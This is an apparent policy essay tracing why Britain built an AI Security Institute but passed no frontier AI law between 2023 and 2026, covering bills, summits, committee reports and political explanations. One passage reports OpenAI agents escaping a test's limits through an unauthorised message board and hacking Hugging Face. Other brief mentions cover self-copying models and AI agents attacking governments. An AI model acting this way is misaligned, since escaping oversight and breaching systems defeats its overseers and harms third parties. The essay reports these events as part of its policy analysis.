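Regulators shared £10 million for research and practical tools to deal with AI in their own fields. The money was part of a package of more than £100 million, which included £80 million for nine new research hubs. Ministers asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April.

In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient", particularly compared with what the leading AI developers earned in Britain alone. It was also a tenth of what ministers first gave the Taskforce. The sum was small given that the white paper left the largest share of the work to existing regulators, relying on them to handle nearly every use of AI in the economy.

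DSIT's own AI staff grew much faster, from about 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at AISI. The department planned to have over 270 in 2024.

### Reports of a draft law

In April 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were considering a law on the most powerful AI models. City AM's *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models*, which relayed the story, said the law would require developers to share their algorithms with the government and show that they had carried out safety tests. Bloomberg's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024) reported similar information from unnamed people familiar with the plans.

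Bloomberg's sources described officials in the "early stages of devising legislation" and said that no bill was imminent, so "drafting" is probably too strong a word. They expected the government to delay even a consultation until after France hosted its AI summit in late 2024 or early 2025.

The reports are believable, but they describe little more than the work that ministers had announced in February. The one new element is the suggestion that companies would have to prove they had tested their models, which would have turned part of the Bletchley Park understanding into law. Sunak's spokesman, Dave Pares, did not confirm plans for a bill. He repeated that the government was in no rush and that every country would eventually need some form of AI legislation.

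The dates matter more than the officials' progress. Sunak had to hold an election by late January 2025. If the consultation was to follow the French summit, he could not have expected to pass the law before the election.

### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, compared with the nine that had joined Sunak's session on testing at Bletchley Park. One of the new companies was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Its inclusion was an achievement, because the organisers of the first summit had thought it impossible to include Chinese companies in talks about testing.

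Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting out the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this. These commitments were much more specific than the Bletchley Park statement on testing. Outsiders can also hold a company to a framework it has published.

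But the Seoul agreement let companies choose their own thresholds and revise them later, although Sunak had said in October that companies should not mark their own homework. No government could penalise a company that ignored its framework. The agreement also made a British law slightly less likely. Under the February conditions, ministers would legislate only if they lost confidence in voluntary measures, and they had just secured a more ambitious set.

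### What Sunak left to the next government

On the second day of the Seoul summit, Sunak called a general election for 4 July. The committee hurried to finish its inquiry and published its final report on 28 May, addressed to the next government. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin read it as an understated "told you so", since MPs had warned the previous August that an election would get in the way of a bill.

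The main recommendation was milder than that. The committee had wanted a bill at once in 2023, but now it said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and the companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Ministers had taken a similar position in February. But the committee wanted the next government to make settling the question a priority and to finish the review of regulators' powers.

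Labour won the election, and Sunak left office on 5 July. His successors inherited AISI and its staff, a promise of funding to the end of the decade, and the commitments from Seoul. Sunak's government had published a list of questions about legislation and some preliminary ideas about thresholds, but it had not published a draft bill or consulted on one. The update on developers' responsibilities was not due until the end of the year.

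Officials may have gone further towards a bill in private. In July 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing noted persistent rumours of a Conservative bill, which many people had expected to make the companies' voluntary safety assessments compulsory. It thought the new government might be able to produce an AI bill fairly soon if the rumours were true.

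## Promised law under Starmer and Burnham, July 2024 to December 2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Sunak's ministers had said they would consider such a law if several conditions held, but Labour attached none. Keir Starmer won a majority of more than 170 seats, enough to pass almost any bill, but never introduced the promised one. By early December 2026 his successor, Andy Burnham, was warning that people might lose control of AI, while Burnham's business secretary argued that a British law would do more harm than good.

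### Peter Kyle's short bill

In February 2024, while Labour was still in opposition, Peter Kyle, who ran DSIT from that July, told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one, so that companies would have to tell the government what they were testing for and what they had found. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, still reminds parliamentarians of his pledge to make the companies' commitments mandatory.

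In the King's Speech on 17 July, the government repeated Labour's promise in vaguer terms, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Newspapers had predicted an AI bill, but none of the about 40 bills listed for the parliamentary session was on AI.

That summer Kyle told technology executives that the bill would do only two things, the Financial Times reported: make the existing voluntary agreements legally binding, and turn AISI into a public body at arm's length from ministers. He promised that it would not become a "Christmas tree", Westminster slang for a bill to which everyone adds a favourite cause. In November he said publicly that he would legislate the following year.

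The bill would have made it harder for companies to withhold a model from AISI and for ministers to reshape AISI. But making the voluntary agreements binding would not have made them stricter, because a law that only enforced the Seoul commitments would have held companies to thresholds they had chosen themselves.

People who wanted wider regulation criticised the bill's narrow scope. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness complained that the government had described the scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out systems such as ChatGPT. The witness had also heard that the consultation would slip into the new year. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* was more sympathetic to a narrow law. It defended leaving most uses of AI to existing regulators, but accepted that many of them lacked money, powers and expertise,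 and that the dangers of frontier AI might need a more central approach.

### The cabinet meeting and the Action Plan

In the month that Kyle promised to legislate, Demis Hassabis presented AI to the cabinet as a solution to the government's problems. Starmer had promised faster growth and better public services but had little money to pay for either.

Matt Clifford had meanwhile been writing a plan for the new government. Starmer published it as the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Most were about computing power, data, skills and getting public bodies to use AI. The government agreed, for instance, to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to set up "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections faster.

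The plan supported AISI's research, and ministers did not drop the bill. In their response to the plan, they repeated that they would consult on legislation for the most powerful models. According to ControlAI, the response also promised to make AISI a statutory body. But the consultation had no owner or date, whereas each part of the growth programme had an owner and often a date. Clifford stayed on to advise Starmer on carrying out the plan.

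### Paris and AISI's new name

On 11 February 2025, Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, the second follow-up to the Bletchley Park summit. About 60 countries signed, including China and India. The government said the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security.

The explanation is believable, though it may be incomplete, as the French had moved the agenda away from the dangers that concerned AISI. It was also convenient, because the only other prominent country to refuse was the United States, where Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. A government planning to regulate American companies had good reason to avoid another quarrel with the American president, but no published document shows that this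 determined its decision.

On 14 February Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not otherwise change. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

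The new name alarmed some MPs. In a Commons debate that December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one speaker objected to the change of remit and argued that ministers must give safety and security equal importance. The criticism is fair on bias, which AISI dropped, but weaker on loss of control. AISI kept testing whether models could copy themselves and, by 2026, was warning the prime minister about AI that builds more AI.

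### A larger bill, and a later one

Ministers had meant to publish Kyle's bill before Christmas 2024, but The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the bill was now unlikely to appear before the summer. Unnamed Labour sources told the paper that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Neither reason appeared in an official statement, and the government still said it intended to consult.

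By June Kyle was also delaying the bill because he now wanted a "comprehensive" one that covered copyright, the Guardian reported, and he would not introduce it before the next session of Parliament. Peers had spent the spring fighting the government over AI companies training their models on books, music and films without paying for them. They had repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill, and ministers got it through partly by promising to return to the subject.

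Copyright was a serious question, and it made sense to settle it with other rules on AI. But musicians, publishers and technology companies disagreed about it far more bitterly than anyone disagreed about letting AISI test a handful of models. Kyle had promised not to load the bill with extra measures, and copyright was a large addition. Once he tied the two together, the testing measure had to wait for agreement on copyright.

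Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him. That December more than 100 parliamentarians joined an appeal, organised by ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's AI minister. Camrose wanted international rules with "tripwires" that would require developers whose models reached a certain level of power to show that they had tested the models and could switch them off. DSIT replied that existing rules already covered AI.

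In the Commons debate two days after the appeal, an MP compared regulating AI to changing the wheel of a racing car. The MP said that heavy lobbying had killed a California bill on catastrophic risks, although four in five Americans supported it, and the MP expected the same in Britain.

Kyle had promised his comprehensive bill for the parliamentary session that opened in 2026, but the session opened without one. On 4 June a peer told the House of Lords that the copyright problem "continues to be kicked down the road" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer also quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient".

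On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Starmer had explored making pre-release testing compulsory, but that the work had lapsed in his last months in office. This is the closest either Labour government is known to have come to keeping the manifesto promise. Compulsory testing was also close to what Kyle had described in 2024, so after two years ministers seem to have returned to roughly the bill they started with.

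### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister. Much of its work went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT under Starmer, became minister for AI with the right to attend cabinet. Khan (2026) reports in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham later said he had needed persuading that AI deserved a minister at cabinet.

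Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser, returned to government as AISI's director. He already knew how to get a prime minister's attention, and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office put it next door to Number 10.

Kyle had wanted to put AISI at arm's length from government, with a legal basis of its own. Burnham instead brought it closer to the centre of government, and did so by announcement. AISI can now warn the prime minister quickly, but it still lacks the independence that would let it criticise the government more easily and make it harder for a later prime minister to abolish.

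In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions on their release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical work but found that this work was not connected to regulatory action, so nobody was responsible for acting on a danger AISI identified.

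### The pressure for a law in September

That July, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The accident gave critics a concrete example. In her letter to Narayan of 4 September, which the House of Commons published, Chi Onwurah asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

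Ten days later a committee of MPs and peers called for a law on broader grounds. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and software that flagged workers for discipline without good cause. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. It was particularly concerned that large developers could pass liability to the businesses that used their systems, which had less money and were less likely to spot a fault. Sunak's officials had used their invented recruitment tool to illustrate the same problem in February 2024.

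Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs that committee, also put forward a bill on superintelligence. ControlAI has published a draft law on the same subject, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems and create powers to monitor and restrict the work leading to them. A British ban could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but not laboratories in California or China. Parliament would also have to define superintelligence, which does not yet exist, precisely enough for a court to recognise an attempt to build it. Sobel is a backbencher, and without government time his bill had as little chance of passing as Lord Holmes's.

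That month ministers left open the possibility of a law. On 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons committee that covers business and science, wrote to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed that he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week, and instead enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

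*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, noted that experts also still disagreed about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Kyle's bill had avoided much of this argument by focusing on access to a few models.

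### The October measures and the Cyber Bill

On 12 October Narayan set out his approach at Imperial College London. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) began with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The four inspectors were a modest start, as they were responsible for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

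The comparison supports building up AISI, but it also shows that AISI lacks a legal right of entry. An Act allowed the inspectors of 1833 to enter a mill whether or not its owner agreed. AISI does have far more expertise than they did, with over a hundred technical specialists by Narayan's count. Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," but did not name a bill.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed what the government would do in the meantime:

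- use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in more government systems, after two pilots had helped find and fix over 1,000;
- plan with the National Cyber Security Centre for serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments normally prepare for;
- look for ways to identify and report near misses as well as actual harm;
- support British firms that check developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems;
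- consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, against risks including loss of control.

Most of these measures protect Britain from dangerous AI rather than stopping anyone from making it. Ahmed (2026) had reported the same emphasis two weeks earlier in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but he announced no penalty for ignoring this.

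The Cyber Bill mainly sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. In a July debate, parliamentarians complained that it had an "AI-shaped hole in it", MLex reported. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation with industry and detailed regulations would follow.

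In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Smith (2026) described a much more powerful clause. On her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to carry out tests and punish those that refused. If an energy company or data centre relied on a model, its developer might count as a critical supplier and so come under the bill. Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it.

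Both descriptions may be accurate, because a broadly worded power can start with a modest purpose. If Smith is right, the Cyber Bill could give Britain its first legal means of making a frontier company test a model, but only if an essential service used that model, however capable it was. Much would also depend on regulations that nobody had yet written, and at the end of November the bill was still not law.

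### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long inquiry on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety, and MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI staff and senior officials appeared last.

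Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praised AISI but found ten gaps around it. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side.

| Gap | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm | Companies decide for themselves how much risk is too much |
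| No statutory power of access | AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees |
| No independent check on safety claims | The public often has to take a company's word |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A model can cause harm before its developer has released it |
| No proof of safety required before release | A company can launch first and learn about dangers later |
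| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Officials may hear of an escaped agent only if the company tells them |
| No power to stop a release | If AISI finds a serious danger, ministers can only ask for a delay |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights |
| Poor liability and redress | An injured person may not be able to sue the company that caused the fault |
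| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees who know of a danger may fear for their jobs |

Kyle's bill would have closed the second gap and perhaps part of the third. The other gaps show how the argument had changed since 2024. Testing a model before release does not stop it from escaping during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents had done.

The committee recommended closing the gaps by combining five approaches: specific laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It thought each inadequate alone. Specific laws are easy to enforce but soon go out of date. A general duty lasts longer, because developers must respond to dangers that Parliament never thought of, but companies and courts have to work out what it requires. Criminal penalties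 can apply to a person who uses a model to plan an attack, but they do not help when a system causes harm that nobody intended.

Byrne and his colleagues also made a commercial case for regulation. Citing OECD estimates, they said AI could raise annual productivity growth by up to 1.3 percentage points, and argued that businesses and the public would not use AI widely unless they trusted it. Michelle Donelan had used the same reasoning in 2023 to justify a Taskforce without legal powers. The growth estimates are not evidence that a law would increase trust more than voluntary testing does.

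The committee acknowledged in its report that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models that are cheap, popular and hard to control afterwards. Parliament could forbid a British hospital to use such a model but could not prevent its release. The committee therefore wanted a global convention as well as domestic law, and asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

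Ministers gave little sign of agreeing to new domestic duties. On 20 November they replied to the human rights committee's September report and again stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November, Burnham announced "the start of a new conversation about AI" to the Liaison Committee of senior MPs. He read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Its scientists believed that, on the current course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee ...". They stressed that they were highly uncertain, including about whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

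A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions also gave Burnham a more immediate reason for concern. He said its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising and reporting such attacks, but it is a large increase for one month.

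The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four principles for an international agreement:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

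Burnham suggested to the committee that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. That would go well beyond the Bletchley Park agreement on testing and help with systems that companies use internally before releasing them. He also put human control first, which the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned only vaguely. Byrne welcomed the principles as an echo of his committee's report. They cover reporting and verification, but not who could halt a release or who would pay for any damage.

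Britain will chair the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November, and AISI is to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the chair. He acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards earlier, given the pace of development. A G20 agreement need not be legally binding, and it will mean little without the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, made the same point about the two countries.

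At home Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He also credited Sunak with creating AISI, which he called "a global asset". Like Sunak, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before his announcement. He said that even people in the companies were worried by the acceleration and wanted governments to intervene. Byrne was less sure that the companies would co-operate. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe.

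### No commitment to a bill

When MPs asked Burnham whether he would bring in an AI bill, he gave no timetable and indicated that countries should agree on common principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He said the Cyber Bill could be used to add some requirements but accepted that it did not fully deal with AI. Khan responded the next day that "Principles are not laws".

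Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He thought a law to slow frontier AI would be counterproductive if it left Britain without access to the best models, and he made the same argument against compulsory testing (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, who heads the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called on developers to allow independent testing of their most powerful models before release. Reynolds disputed only whether Parliament should require such tests.

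When he spoke of making risks go away, he was answering a claim that neither committee had made. He was right that one country cannot control what companies build abroad, but Parliament can set conditions for selling a product in Britain, as it does for imported medicines and cars. His most serious argument is the danger of losing access, and there is some evidence on it. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7 per cent of model releases came to Britain later than to the United States, or not at all. In the EU, which has a comprehensive AI law, the figure was 11 per cent.

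If the whole difference were due to regulation, the harm would be real but fairly small, since most models still reached Europe on time. Britain might do worse than the EU, because companies would lose less by staying out of a smaller market. A short delay could also matter more than it used to, if attackers get a powerful new model before British defenders do. But Kyle's version of the law would have required little more than the testing most companies already allowed.

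## Explanations for fast institutions and no law

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up a testing body and held an international summit within months. In the three years after the summit, neither he nor two Labour prime ministers passed a law on frontier AI. John Kingdon's theory of agenda-setting, in which a problem, a solution and favourable politics must coincide, explains much of the speed. It explains the lack of a law less well, and there are at least six other explanations for that.

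### The three streams in 2023

ChatGPT made AI widely familiar in late 2022, and in May 2023 warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and the company heads, along with the extinction statement, made the risk hard for ministers to ignore by showing that people who built the technology were afraid of it. A solution was already available. Tony Blair and William Hague had proposed a public AI laboratory that February to make Britain more competitive, and the government had recently built two unusual institutions, the Vaccine Taskforce and ARIA. The politics were also favourable, because Sunak wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit and nobody powerful objected to voluntary testing.

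Matt Clifford and Henry de Zoete were the main policy entrepreneurs. Clifford knew the company heads and helped design the Taskforce. De Zoete knew the senior officials and arranged for them to hear the companies' warnings. Ian Hogarth joined later and made the unit credible to researchers.

Almost any success can be described as three streams meeting, so testing the theory requires a case in which one was missing, such as the years before ChatGPT. James Phillips was in Number 10 by 2020, AI researchers were privately warning his team, and ministers were creating ARIA. But Dunn reports that when Phillips raised the political dangers of AI with MPs in 2021, one of them asked him what AI was. No AI safety body followed. Some of the people and part of the solution were in place two years early, but they achieved little until the public noticed the problem. This supports Kingdon's view that policy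 entrepreneurs can take advantage of favourable conditions but cannot create them.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's rival theory, which emphasises sudden change, helps to explain why the March 2023 white paper survived. They would expect policy to change sharply when an issue moves to people with little stake in existing policy. After frontier AI moved to Number 10 and a unit that answered directly to Sunak, policy on it changed within weeks. Regulation, which stayed with the DSIT officials who had written the white paper, hardly changed.

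### What Kingdon's model leaves out

By July 2024 the streams had met again, this time in favour of a law. Ministers accepted that the problem was serious, Peter Kyle had a short bill in mind, and Labour had a majority of more than 170 and a manifesto promise. Kyle also ran the responsible department, so he was much better placed than any outside policy entrepreneur, but no bill appeared.

Kingdon set out to explain how an issue gets attention, and attention was enough for a Taskforce. Sunak needed only one department and the Treasury to co-operate. An Act needs many more people to agree over a much longer period, and any of them can delay it. Kingdon's model also explains little about bargaining power, which decided the dispute over model weights.

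Kingdon's terms do describe what happened to AI inside Starmer's government. When Demis Hassabis addressed the cabinet in November 2024, ministers had spent their first months discovering how little money they had. Simon Case, then cabinet secretary, told Dunn that the presentations made them think, "This is the way out of this problem." Sunak had treated advanced AI as a problem in 2023, but Starmer's ministers saw it as a solution to their lack of money, so they had less reason to start an argument with the companies that made it.

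### The change of government as a test

Starmer's victory changed the prime minister, the governing party, the parliamentary calendar and the official position on legislation. AISI and Clifford stayed, and the government still faced the same few American companies and the same weak economy. Two researchers on the political left thought that choosing Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan suggested "more continuity than change" (Shearer and Davies, 2026, in *Code Dependency*).

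If the main obstacle had been Sunak's dislike of regulation or the approaching election, a bill should have appeared in 2024 or 2025, but none did. Either the main obstacle affected both governments, or a new one replaced it. The comparison between the two governments is imperfect because Donald Trump won the American election only four months after Labour won the British one.

| Explanation | What it predicts for a government with a majority and a promise |
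|---|---|
| The chosen tools needed no Act | A bill as soon as ministers want something only an Act can provide |
| Ministers wanted evidence before law | A bill once tests have shown serious dangers |
| AISI depended on companies' goodwill | No bill that the companies dislike |
| Growth and relations with Washington came first | Delay, especially after Trump took office |
| Only a few people were committed to a law | Delay, and little protest about it |
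| Time ran out | An early bill, with years left before the next election |

### Tools that needed no Act

Sunak could get a testing body, its budget and a summit without legislation, so he had little practical need for a bill in 2023. Three years later, Burnham likewise needed no new Act for his cabinet committee, his plan for a G20 agreement or his offer of AISI's expertise to other countries, which the Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026.

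Ministers did turn to Parliament when they wanted to impose duties. Their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines. They chose to add their AI measures to this bill, so they did not have to find parliamentary time for a separate one. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described the legislative part of the October package as "tweaks".

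This explains why the institutions came first, but it can't explain why there was still no law in the years after 2024, because Labour had promised measures that required an Act. AISI may have reduced the pressure for a law, since ministers accused of doing nothing could point to a respected institute.

### Waiting for evidence

Sunak argued in October 2023 that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. If ignorance was the real obstacle, ministers should have moved towards a law as AISI learned more and been willing to say which findings would be enough to justify one.

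AISI learned a great deal from its tests. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute was working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. But ministers introduced no frontier AI bill in response to any of its results, including the simulated network break-ins it reported in December 2026.

The reasons for waiting also changed. Sunak's ministers said they knew too little. By December 2026 AISI was warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, objected that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China and that acting alone might cut Britain off from the technology, but he did not argue that the evidence was thin, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This suggests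 that more evidence was never going to be enough by itself to end the delay, though it doesn't show that Sunak's ministers were insincere, since Reynolds belonged to another party and they did know too little in 2023.

Waiting for proof could also go on indefinitely, because a test can reveal a danger but passing one does not prove that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

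### Dependence on the companies

AISI needs the companies' permission to do its main job, and might lose it if the government threatened them with a law. Officials thought this way in 2023, when they gave up asking for model weights. Shearer and Davies admired AISI as proof of how fast a state can acquire expertise, but feared it might end up providing "free services (and free PR)" to large technology companies. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants a statutory right of access, wants ministers to protect the voluntary co-operation that made AISI's work possible.

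Kyle's bill weakens this explanation, because it would have ended much of the dependence by turning the companies' existing promises into legal duties. There is no public evidence that any company threatened to withdraw its models over the bill.

The interruption of September 2026 is another test. Losing access should have removed the main reason for avoiding a law, since ministers had less goodwill to protect, but they still brought forward no frontier AI bill. However, the White House had reversed its request by mid-October, which left little time to change policy, and the companies had not chosen to break off relations.

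AISI also has not behaved as if it were afraid of upsetting the industry. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), publicly warned Burnham about the pace of the companies' work. Dependence on the companies explains the terms officials accepted in 2023 better than it explains Labour's failure to legislate.

### Growth and Washington

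Labour was counting on AI to improve both the economy and the public finances. Kyle spoke of "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector, and the June 2025 Spending Review mentioned AI in 38 places and gave it £2 billion in new funding, according to Dunn. Lobbyists reminded ministers that Britain was a small market, and that American companies could avoid it and take their planned data centres elsewhere. Shearer and Davies recall Kyle's view that governments should deal with the technology giants with "a sense of humility".

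The timing also fits this explanation. Kyle was still promising a law in November 2024, the month of Trump's election, but by February 2025 unnamed Labour sources were blaming the delay partly on a wish to stay aligned with Washington. Reynolds later made part of this argument on the record when he warned about losing access to the best models.

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, takes this argument further in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She contends that in 2025 Britain moved away from AI safety altogether to match American priorities. Her evidence includes Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration and AISI's new name. She also notes that AISI dropped phrases such as "societal impacts" from its public material, and that Britain and the United States proposed renaming the international network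 of safety institutes, but the network rejected the idea.

She is right that AISI lost interest in bias, but she goes too far in saying that it now works only on security, because it kept testing for loss of control. Her own account also contains evidence that Britain acted independently of Washington. Britain kept helping to lead the network's joint tests after the Americans stopped taking part. It also renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before Washington renamed its own, so British ministers may have been guessing at what the Trump administration wanted rather than following an instruction.

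Labour was also willing to regulate American technology companies on other subjects. In his October 2026 speech Narayan took credit for a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a ban on social media for under-16s. He also boasted of standing up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk. The clause that Smith found in the Cyber Bill might let ministers inspect foreign AI companies. So fear of Washington and of losing investment did not rule out all regulation. That fear seems to have mattered most where the harm was still in the future and few voters were asking for a rule.

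### Who wanted a law

Polls show that the public wanted regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and found that 72 per cent would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations on it, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. In the same survey, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power they still lack for frontier models. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, 87 per cent said they would support making developers prove their systems safe before release.

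These are very large majorities, but people give up nothing by telling a pollster that companies should have to prove their products safe. The results do not show how many people would change their vote over the issue, and a minister who breaks a promise mainly has to worry about those people.

The organised groups also wanted different laws. Unions had drafted an AI bill about rights at work, musicians and publishers wanted payment for the use of their material, and ControlAI wanted to stop superintelligence. A short bill about testing a handful of models was not any group's first choice.

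Parliament had few specialists to push for an AI law. A lobbyist for a large technology company told Dunn that perhaps 30 parliamentarians really understood AI, and that meaningful regulation was therefore a distant prospect. The number is a guess, and the lobbyist's job is easier if few parliamentarians understand AI. More than 100 parliamentarians later joined ControlAI's appeal, though signing it takes much less effort than passing a bill.

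There was also no settled department to fight for the bill. In *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* (2025), Critch and Luke, two academics who study British politics, describe nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", in which governments kept launching initiatives and left behind a fragmented set of institutions. They are mainly interested in whether Labour's plans for growth can work, but fragmentation also hurts a bill, which needs one department to defend it for years.

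Burnham then abolished the department that had been responsible for it. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), he spread technology policy across the government in his first week and declared the cost of living, devolution and social care his priorities. The enlarged business department would be a natural sponsor for a law on AI companies, but it is run by Reynolds, who argued against one.

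A few people who had Sunak's attention could get an institute set up, because he could order it himself. Many of the same people remained influential under Labour. Clifford advised Starmer, and de Zoete was one of the two AISI directors who wrote to Burnham. They could still reach a prime minister, but a bill also needs support from a government department and the governing party.

The main evidence against this explanation is Labour's manifesto, which formally committed the whole party to binding regulation. But no large rebellion followed when the promise lapsed, which suggests the commitment was weak. Support had broadened by late 2026. Breese attributes some of the growing pressure to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and to reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United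 States. If thin support was the main obstacle, a bill should now be getting easier to pass.

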